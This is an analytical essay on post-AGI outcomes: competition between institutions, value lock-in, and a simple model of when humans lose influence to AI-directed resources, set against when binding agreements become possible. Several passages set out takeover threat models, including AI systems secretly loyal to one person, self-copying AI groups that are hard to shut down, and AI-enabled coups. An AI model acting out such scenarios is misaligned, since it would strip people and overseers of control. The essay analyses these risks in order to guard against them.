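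In *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025*, Schaeffer (2025) summarized a talk arguing that competition selects among institutions, because a society's institutions affect how well it competes as well as how well its members live. On this argument, a technology that looks harmless can make people worse off if it favors institutions that limit their welfare. Schaeffer couldn't tell whether the talk was "full of platitudes" or clearly wrong. The steps are hard to deny, but the conclusion only applies under "sufficiently competitive conditions", and the argument doesn't establish whether the future will be competitive enough.

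*Conflict and the Evolution of Societies*, by Levine and Modica, concludes that in the long run conflict favors institutions that maximize free resources, which are what remains of a society's output after it has paid for subsistence, work incentives, transfers such as welfare, and its elites. Suppose a state's people produce 100 units and cost 70, leaving 30 free. If spending 10 more on schools raises output by 15, the state has 35 free units and can beat a rival that didn't build the schools. But if machines produce the 100 units whether or not anyone goes to school, spending 10 on schools leaves only 20 free, so conflict would favor states that close their schools.

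Liam Patell, of the research organization GovAI, replied to MacInnes at the same workshop. He used evolutionary game theory, which studies how successful strategies spread, to argue that citizens' welfare can survive competition under certain conditions. One such condition, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*, is that only two states compete.

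MacInnes argues that competition can hurt citizens, and Patell argues that it doesn't have to, so both could be right. A simple calculation, which is not Patell's model, suggests one reason the number of states might matter. Suppose that in any decade each state has a 5 percent chance of getting a government that cuts welfare to gain an edge, and that one such government forces the others to follow. The chance that welfare survives the decade is then 90 percent with two states but only 36 percent with 20.

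Patell's result is somewhat encouraging if the United States and China end up as the only powers that matter. But it shows only that a good equilibrium exists, and the two states might not reach it. The Cold War seems to support Patell, since the United States created Medicare during it. But both superpowers still needed workers and soldiers, and no pair of rivals has yet had to decide how to treat people it did not need.

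Ending competition might not help citizens much either. *War, Interaction Capacity, and the Structures of State Systems* argues that leaders try to maximize their resources whatever the level of outside competition, and so questions the familiar idea that war drives states to take more from their people. The dominant states that Levine and Modica describe also have inefficiently high taxes, well-paid officials and low welfare. A settlement would therefore need terms that protect citizens, because peace alone would not make governments treat them generously.

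### Whose values would last

Robin Hanson fears that a coordinated civilization would fix in place narrow values that later generations could not escape. He also worries about cultural drift. As Duvenaud explains it, much of the world now shares one culture, which changes without anyone steering it and has few rivals to replace it if it goes wrong. If nothing is weeding out bad ideas today, a settlement made now could preserve some of them for a very long time.

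History seems to support Hanson. If people a thousand years ago had been able to make their values permanent, none of the moral progress since then would have happened. Future people might likewise be glad that nobody let the present generation make its values permanent.

Duvenaud calls the appearance of steady moral progress "a moral optical illusion". People measure progress by their own values, so the past looks worse the further back they look. If values keep changing, the future will also move away from today's values and get worse by today's standards. Future beings will probably approve of their own values whatever happens, so he sees no need to worry on their behalf. He thinks people want their values to last almost by definition, but that they should preserve them in an abstract form, without details that only suit the present.

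Wiblin objected that this depends on moral anti-realism, the view that there are no moral facts independent of what anyone thinks. If ethics is more like science, freezing it in the year 1000 would have made mistakes permanent. Duvenaud replied that even if there are moral facts, competition gives AI systems no reason to care about them. That is a good argument against leaving the outcome to competition, but not against a settlement under which people keep arguing and sometimes change their minds.

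His claim about definitions is also too quick. Someone who learns how chickens live and stops eating them may feel that she has finally understood her own values, not lost them. Duvenaud can allow for this, because he says people who want moral progress can make progress itself the value they preserve, even if many of their particular views change. Hanson's objection would then be mostly about how much else the founders tried to preserve.

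Some people would rather hand over control to AI. Wiblin gave the best reason, which is that AI systems may turn out to have wellbeing, or preferences that matter morally, while most people may only want to use them. If people made that arrangement permanent, anyone who cared about the welfare of all minds might prefer AI to take over.

Duvenaud regards this as a corner case. Human civilization has produced slavery and oppressive governments, and he sees no reason to expect an AI civilization still driven by competition to treat its weaker AI systems any better. This is a stronger argument against handing control to whatever AI systems happen to win than against handing it to systems that people have good reason to think are kinder than themselves, if anyone learns how to identify them.

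He also distrusts people's first reaction to such questions. Many say they don't really care who runs the Earth in a thousand years, and he once felt the same. Then he thought about his children having children, and asked on which day somebody would starve them or replace them.

People also disagree with one another. Wiblin notes that followers of different religions and philosophies often want the same next steps, such as better health and education, but might want radically different things once they had the power to get exactly what they wanted. Duvenaud agrees this is a huge problem, but says it affects every plan for the future, and that a compromise among people is still better than whatever competition would produce.

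### Room for correction

Nobody has a complete design for a settlement that would last without freezing its mistakes. After the 2025 workshop, Duvenaud wrote in *Summary of our workshop on post-AGI outcomes* that the best plan still seemed to be to "ask AI what to do and hope property rights hold". In May 2026, the announcement of a third workshop, *Upcoming workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, still included the question of what good stable states the world might reach.

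The founders of a settlement could not write down every correction in advance. *Liberalism Forever* (2026) cites as a warning Karl Marx, who projected the trends of early industrial society forward and expected a crisis. Instead, democratic governments built welfare states, in ways that nobody could have predicted in detail. This suggests preserving the means of correction rather than a list of answers. But the founders could not simply copy those democracies, because the workers who benefited could also withhold their labor.

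Germany's constitution forbids any amendment that would abolish democracy or the protection of human dignity, but legislators have amended other parts of it more than 60 times since 1949. A settlement could likewise make a few things permanent, such as a ban on conquest and a guaranteed share of resources for people, and let later generations change almost everything else.

If votes on those changes depended on wealth or population, the fastest-growing group would eventually control them. Wiblin thinks this may be the trickiest problem. Suppose a group starts with 1 percent of the votes, and its numbers grow 0.1 percentage points a year faster than everyone else's. It will have half the votes after about 4,600 years, which is not long for a settlement meant to last millions of years. Duvenaud sees the same danger in a basic income, because natural selection will favor whoever best fits the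 rules for receiving one. If every child qualifies and nothing limits births, the families that have the most children will eventually outnumber everyone else. The settlement would have to fix each group's share of the votes or limit growth, and people might hate either option.

An expiry date could be a disaster for people, though it seems an easy way to keep the terms open. In the earlier bargaining example, waiting cut people's share from 60 units to 16. If a treaty expired after 50 years, people would have to renegotiate from the weaker position. Regular reviews would be safer if they could change the rules without renegotiating people's basic share.

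The enforcer has to be correctable as well, but if one party can change it alone, the others have no reason to trust it. The founders could require that a large majority of the parties, including people, consent to any change, and that a waiting period follow before it takes effect. Requiring everyone's consent would make correction too hard, because any one party could block it. In the old Polish parliament, a single deputy could veto a whole session's laws, which made reform very difficult, and by 1795 Poland's neighbors had divided up the country.

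A settlement should also leave room for communities to live differently and learn from each other. *Technological Change and the International System* found, using two centuries of data, that countries adopted new technology faster when power was less concentrated among states. The paper attributes this to leaders' fear of attack or coercion, so a peaceful settlement might slow adoption somewhat. The settlement could still keep part of what Hanson values in competition if people were free to move to communities that were doing better and no community could conquer another.

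If the test of a good future is whether people approve of it, as Duvenaud suggests, persuasive AI systems could pass by changing what people think. The stored copies that Finnveden and his co-authors describe might help, because an old system restarted after a century could point out how opinions had changed and who had gained from it. It would have to advise the living, not overrule them, or the founders would still be in charge.

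## Which comes first

A settlement could protect people for a very long time, but only if they reach it while they still have a say in its terms. Nobody can predict when people will lose that say or when large agreements will become stable, but a simple calculation can help explain what determines which comes first.

### How long the window stays open

Suppose people direct 95 percent of the world's resources, and AI systems direct the other 5 percent toward ends that no person chose. People then direct 19 times as much as AI systems do. If the resources directed by AI systems grow faster than those directed by people, this ratio falls every year. If people need at least half of all resources to shape a settlement, they can no longer shape one once the ratio falls below 1 to 1.

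Call people's share today h0, the share at which the window closes h1, and the gap between the two growth rates g. The number of years until the window closes is

(1/g) × ln[(h0 / (1 − h0)) × ((1 − h1) / h1)].

In the example, the expression in square brackets is 19, and its natural logarithm is 2.94. If g is 0.2, the window closes after 14.7 years, and if g is 0.4, it closes after 7.4 years. The lower value corresponds roughly to human-directed resources growing by 5 percent a year and machine-directed ones by 28 percent.

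People are in time if they become able to make large binding agreements before they lose influence. If gaining that ability takes 12 years, they have 2.7 years to spare when g is 0.2, but they are 4.6 years late when g is 0.4. These numbers are only illustrations, because nobody has measured any of them.

The decline also looks harmless at first. When g is 0.2, people still direct 87 percent of resources after five years and 72 percent after ten. A government that became alarmed only when people's share fell to 75 percent would already have used 9.2 of its 14.7 years.

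### Tools that help machines more than people

Duvenaud worries that better tools for making agreements could backfire, because AI systems will find them easier to use than people will. If the tools in the model cut people's wait for binding agreements from 12 years to 8 but raise g from 0.2 to 0.4, the window closes after 7.4 years, about eight months before people can make those agreements. Without the tools, people would have had 2.7 years to spare.

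More generally, people are in time if their wait multiplied by g is less than 2.94. In the example, the tools raise this product from 2.4 to 3.2, which is above the limit. With a wait of eight years, people would still be in time if g stayed below about 0.37. So a tool that helps people reach agreements sooner must also leave machine growth slow enough for those agreements to come in time.

Duvenaud gave 80,000 Hours one reason why tools for making agreements might affect machine growth. People keep trying to build decentralized autonomous organizations, which run on rules written in software and have no managers. Most attempts fail, but he fears that one could accidentally produce a group of AI systems that supports itself, makes copies and is very hard to shut down. He expects that every month somebody will give an AI system a bitcoin wallet and tell it to make money. One such system might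 not matter much, but if many of them could make reliable contracts with each other, they could pool their money and rent more computers.

Ordinary companies might matter more. Many deals still involve people because somebody has to judge whether the other side is honest and what to do if it isn't. If AI agents could check each other's records and settle disputes in seconds, companies would have less reason to keep those people. A cheap AI arbitrator would greatly help the unpaid website designer described earlier, but it could also help businesses run without human staff.

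The same tools could also slow machine growth. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* suggests that better coordination may be close to necessary for getting through the arrival of powerful AI safely, because competition will otherwise push developers to go as fast as they can. If the tools cut the wait to eight years and early agreements among developers kept g at 0.2, people would have 6.7 years to spare. But this depends on the developers wanting to slow down, and Karnofsky doubts that many of them do.

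Who uses the tools first also matters. If the tools cut people's wait to eight years, but machine growth speeds up only after the first four, the window closes after 9.4 years instead of 7.4, and people are in time. But if businesses adopt the tools before diplomats do, as Forethought expects, machines would benefit early, while governments were still deciding whether to trust the tools.

Duvenaud is inclined to develop the technology faster despite this worry. In the model, that is reasonable if early agreements would slow the race, or if machines would soon get such tools anyway. The second condition may well hold, since AI companies have good commercial reasons to build agents that can deal with each other. In that case, a public project that gave people access to similar tools would shorten their wait without getting the tools to machines much sooner.

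### What faster research does to both sides

AI systems that do AI research could change both the wait and g. According to *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a 2026 post on the blog Noahpinion, automated research could greatly speed up AI progress with little warning, and much of the best information about it stays inside companies. So g could jump before any government noticed.

Faster research would also bring forward the inspection methods and secure hardware that large agreements need. If it halved the whole wait and doubled g, the wait would fall from 12 years to 6 and the window would close after 7.4 years. People would still be in time, but with half as much time to spare.

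But research can't speed up everything an agreement needs. Suppose six of the 12 years go to technical work and six to politics, such as negotiating, passing laws and learning to trust an inspector. Doubling the speed of research cuts the technical work to three years but leaves the politics at six, so people wait nine years and miss the window by more than a year and a half. In this example, they are late if research speeds up by more than about 45 percent.

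AI systems that coordinate with each other don't have to win elections or explain a treaty to the public. Faster research would therefore bring forward coordination among AIs more than AI-assisted coordination among humans. This is perhaps the best reason to share Duvenaud's worry, and it applies even if nobody builds special tools for coordination.

Politics can speed up in an emergency. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had been discussing a ban on nuclear tests since 1958, and they signed one less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. The ban left out underground tests, partly because the three countries could not agree on inspections. So a crisis can make governments willing to reach an agreement, but they may still lack a way to verify it.

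A crisis can also divide people. Duvenaud credits the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein with observing that after some disasters, everybody agrees that something terrible happened but not on what it was. After Covid, some people concluded that public health officials had done too little, while others thought they had massively overreacted. Duvenaud can imagine that if an AI influencer started a destructive cult and somebody shut it down, half the public would demand protection for AI cults and the other half would demand a ban.

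### What the model leaves out

Nobody knows how much influence people need to shape a settlement. If they need 80 percent of resources, and g is 0.2, the window closes after 7.8 years. If 20 percent is enough, it stays open for 21.7 years. With a 12-year wait, people are more than four years late in the first case and have almost ten years to spare in the second. If people direct 99 percent of resources today instead of 95, they gain about eight years.

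It is also unclear what counts as machine-directed. An owner who lets AI manage her fortune unsupervised has lost very little if she would approve of its decisions. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson adds that even if AI systems earned wages, competition among them could push those wages down to the cost of running them, because companies can quickly add more computers. The systems would then have almost nothing to save, so the share of resources that humans direct might not shrink at all.

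Influence also can't be measured by a single number. People might own 80 percent of all wealth but control only 30 percent of the world's military force. Their average share would be above half, but their wealth would be of little use if whoever controlled the other 70 percent of military force could take it.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, by Sienicki and Sienicki, has a similar difficulty because it compares the growth of AI's capabilities with the growth of people's capacity to control them, and neither has an agreed measure. It also points out that a widening gap doesn't prove that people have lost control, since the safeguards may still have a margin, and that a constant gap may already be unsafe. Likewise, people could be in trouble even if machine-directed resources stopped growing faster than other resources.

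In the model, the wait also doesn't depend on people's influence, though losing influence could make it longer. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI may give states unprecedented power over culture and behavior, which could make it harder for people to coordinate. Duvenaud doubts that governments would let the public use AI to organize a really effective protest. He expects them to keep fully obedient systems for themselves and leave everybody else with "hobbled civilian versions". If he is right, the best tools for reaching agreements could exist for years before most people were allowed to use them.

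### What Duvenaud and Wiblin expect

People often tell Duvenaud not to worry, because AI systems will soon solve coordination problems for everyone. He agrees that this could work if capabilities jumped sharply, everybody got the new systems on the same day, and everybody asked them what to do for the good of humanity and then did it. But he expects AI to improve gradually and to spread roughly according to the power people already have. Competition would keep people using it mostly for their own interests, so there would never be a moment when everyone suddenly became able to coordinate.

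This is a good argument against expecting AI to easily help people coordinate before they lose influence. It is weaker against Davidson's view, which only requires a few dozen leaders to coordinate. If powerful people get AI sooner, those leaders would be among the first to have it, which might even help them reach an early agreement.

Duvenaud's estimate of 70 to 80 percent is for a world in 2100 in which almost everything he values is gone. People might not literally be dead, he says, but they might have had to become poor digital copies that nobody ever runs. His main reason is that success would be unprecedented. In his view, every animal has had to evolve into something unrecognizable or die, and the same is true of people unless they get control of the process.

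Duvenaud's estimate of the chance of disaster depends heavily on what he values. Wiblin asked what it would be if Duvenaud considered a future full of intelligent competitors to be good, even one he doesn't find beautiful. Duvenaud said only 5 or 10 percent, roughly the chance he gives to a stable world power that gets values mostly wrong. Two people could therefore agree on everything that will happen by 2100 and still put the chance of disaster at 75 percent and 7 percent.

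His view that competition will probably win is also tentative. He told 80,000 Hours that he had only just started thinking about what is likely to win at the highest level, and that nobody should take his answer very seriously. He has thought about how people might lose influence but did not calculate how quickly they will, so the high estimate is best read as a warning.

Wiblin has the opposite intuition. He expects that either one group will take over completely or the main powers, seeing that the alternative is destruction, will negotiate a division of the resources beyond Earth. He also sees a long trend toward larger political units as travel and communication have become faster. He thinks this makes a single government over everyone more likely, provided it forms before people spread into space.

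The trend is less clear than Wiblin suggests. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 today, mostly because empires broke up. But military power, which matters most for the kind of division he has in mind, is still concentrated in a few states. Duvenaud argues that a world power would also have to control a global culture that nobody steers now, which could take a lot of resources.

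Wiblin's reason for expecting a deal is incomplete too, because the leading states also have to trust each other to keep it. His forecast therefore depends on inspection and enforcement arriving early enough. If they do, the leading states could reach a settlement in time, though most people might have no part in it.

### A takeover could come first

Others expect a much faster change to decide which comes first. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) worry that one state alone could develop superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. They think that state could gain a "strategic monopoly" on power and overwhelm its rivals as completely as the conquistadors did the Aztecs. In the model, everyone else's influence would then vanish at once instead of shrinking for 15 years.

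Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) warns that a very small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power, including in an established democracy. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them, so they would not need to persuade anyone to join the coup. The head of an AI project could also build systems secretly loyal to him or her.

If a takeover happened within five years, the gradual process would hardly matter, because with g at 0.2, people would still direct about 87 percent of resources when the takeover began. Somebody who expects one that soon has good reason to worry about coups and dangerous AI systems first.

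But gradual loss can make a takeover easier. Duvenaud, who thinks the most likely future combines the two, gave the example of a man who announces on the radio that he is the new president. Today, officials who know some soldiers can call them and find out whether it is true. If robots had replaced the soldiers, only the few people with administrator access would know who was in charge. The plotters would no longer need to convince the army, which may be the hardest part of a coup today.

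A risk of takeover makes waiting more dangerous even when g is low. Suppose that every year there is a 5 percent chance that somebody seizes control. People then have a 54 percent chance of getting through a 12-year wait and a 66 percent chance of getting through an eight-year one. Tools that shorten the wait from 12 years to eight are therefore worth having, unless they also help people trying to seize control and so raise the yearly risk above about 7.4 percent.

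The fear of a takeover could itself cause a war. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that states seeing a rival approach superintelligence may be tempted "to act before their window closes". Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, once proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program. Neither attack took place, but a government that expected to lose everything might show less restraint.

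Hendrycks and colleagues propose deterrence, in which states threaten to sabotage any AI project that might give one of them a monopoly, using anything from cyberattacks to strikes on data centers. They think this situation already exists by default, and that states should stabilize it by making clear what would provoke an attack, placing data centers far from cities and letting rivals see inside them. This limited form of coordination wouldn't require anybody to trust a promise.

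Deterrence could keep the window from closing suddenly, but only if states could detect a dangerous project in time. A breakthrough by AI researchers working inside an existing data center might look like ordinary business from outside. Deterrence would not stop the gradual loss of influence, because two states could deter each other for decades while both became less dependent on their own people. Hendrycks and colleagues also urge states to strengthen their economies and armed forces with AI, which would probably increase g.

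### Slowing automation

Anyone who expects people to lose influence gradually has a reason to slow automation. If g fell from 0.2 to 0.15, the window would stay open for 19.6 years, almost five years longer. Slower research would also help, even though it would delay the inspection methods. If research ran at half speed in the example where politics takes six years, people would wait 18 years, but the window would stay open for more than 29.

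Duvenaud thinks it would be good if everyone could coordinate to delay much more powerful AI systems. He compares this to Kickstarter, where people who pledge money to a project pay only if enough others pledge too. He would join if everybody else did, but he doesn't think it's very feasible. He also expects that a delay would in practice merge most private AI projects into government programs. This worries him because it would be hard to recover if somebody who didn't care about the public captured one of those programs. He considers a delay of this kind barely better than no delay.

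A slowdown by one bloc alone adds much less time than a general one. Suppose two equal blocs share the machine economy and g is 0.2 in both. The window stays open for 29.4 years if both cut g to 0.1, but for 17.4 years if only one does, and by then the other bloc has about 85 percent of machine-directed resources. Few governments would accept that for less than three extra years. A general slowdown therefore requires much of the coordination it is meant to allow time for.

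Davidson instead objects that it could be a grave mistake to keep AI from replacing people once there is strong evidence that its goals are sound, because people are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent. Slowing down until that evidence exists is consistent with his argument. But a permanent rule that people must make every important decision would give up much of what good AI could offer, including better decisions about how to coordinate.

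A narrower slowdown might satisfy both. Governments could automate factories and offices quickly but keep people in the armed forces, police and courts, where replacing them would do most to help a coup. This would cost far less than slowing the whole economy. Military competition makes it difficult, since Hendrycks and colleagues consider it increasingly essential to integrate AI into military command. Rivals would probably need to agree on limits and inspect each other's forces, though counting soldiers is easier than tracking progress in algorithms.

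### Choosing which tools to speed up

Forethought's policy of speeding up only selected tools makes sense if general progress in coordination might help machines more than people. The nonprofit says it isn't yet confident which tools are best and hasn't seen a convincing analysis from anyone else. Under the model, one test is whether a tool would shorten people's wait by more than it would shorten the window.

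Tools for slow public decisions do well on this test. An AI system that helps legislators understand a treaty could save them months, but companies trying to run without people would have little use for it. Forethought also proposes "charter tech", which would help people foresee how a set of rules will affect later decisions. The founders of a settlement could use it to look for a clause that would let the fastest-growing group take over. Somebody planning to exploit such a clause could use the same tool to find it, so everyone at the negotiations would need access.

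Markets will probably supply many other tools without help. Duvenaud suspects that people already have incentives to build coordination technology in general, and cites cryptocurrency as an example. Investors already pay for forecasts of prices, but nobody has the same reason to pay for forecasts of what would happen if governments cooperated. Public money would therefore make more difference to those forecasts than to automated contracting, and would be less likely to speed up machines.

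The tools might also be a risk. If every government negotiated through the same AI model, one flaw or hidden loyalty could affect all sides of a treaty. Governments could repeat the negotiation on unrelated models, including older and simpler ones, and have people investigate any differences in the results. These checks would take time, but they would add little to a wait that already lasts years.

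### Promising shares early

If Wiblin is right that the powers will divide resources either way, deciding who gets a share matters more than slowing everything down. People could try to settle this now because, as in the earlier bargaining example, the best time to ask is before the other side can refuse. A guarantee that people will always receive at least 20 percent of resources requires nobody to give anything up while people direct 95 percent. Others would have to give up resources to honor it only after people had lost most of their influence, which is when people would need it.

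Early promises could also make the race itself less dangerous. Suppose two states are competing for a prize of 100 units, and each has an even chance of winning. By skipping safety tests, a state can raise its chance to 60 percent, but suffers 5 units of damage on average. If the winner takes everything, skipping the tests gains a state 10 units on average, which is more than the damage. But if the two states have promised that the loser will get 40 units, winning is worth only 20 units more than losing. Skipping the tests then gains a state only 2 units on average, which is less than the damage, so neither state has a reason to do it.

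This works only if each state believes the winner will share the gains as promised. A state with a strategic monopoly could keep all 100 units, and an AI system that took over would never have promised anything. Duvenaud likes the idea of mechanisms that would always give people part of the surplus, but he thinks they are much more fragile than they seem. A guarantee that only a court could enforce would do little to reassure someone who expects a takeover within a few years.

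Promises could still make a stronger agreement easier to reach. States could agree on the shares now, while nobody knows who will win, and add inspection and deposits as these become possible. They would then only have to negotiate enforcement later, when they might have much less time. But an early promise could do harm if governments treated it as a solution and stopped working on enforcement.

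Whichever danger a government expects, it will need to know how fast AI is advancing. The Noahpinion post recommends that AI companies disclose more about how much of their research they have automated, how they manage the risks and what has gone wrong. These reports would not slow AI progress by themselves, and some companies might object that they reveal useful secrets. But a government that learned of a jump in g two years late would have lost more than a quarter of a 7.4-year window before it could begin to respond.
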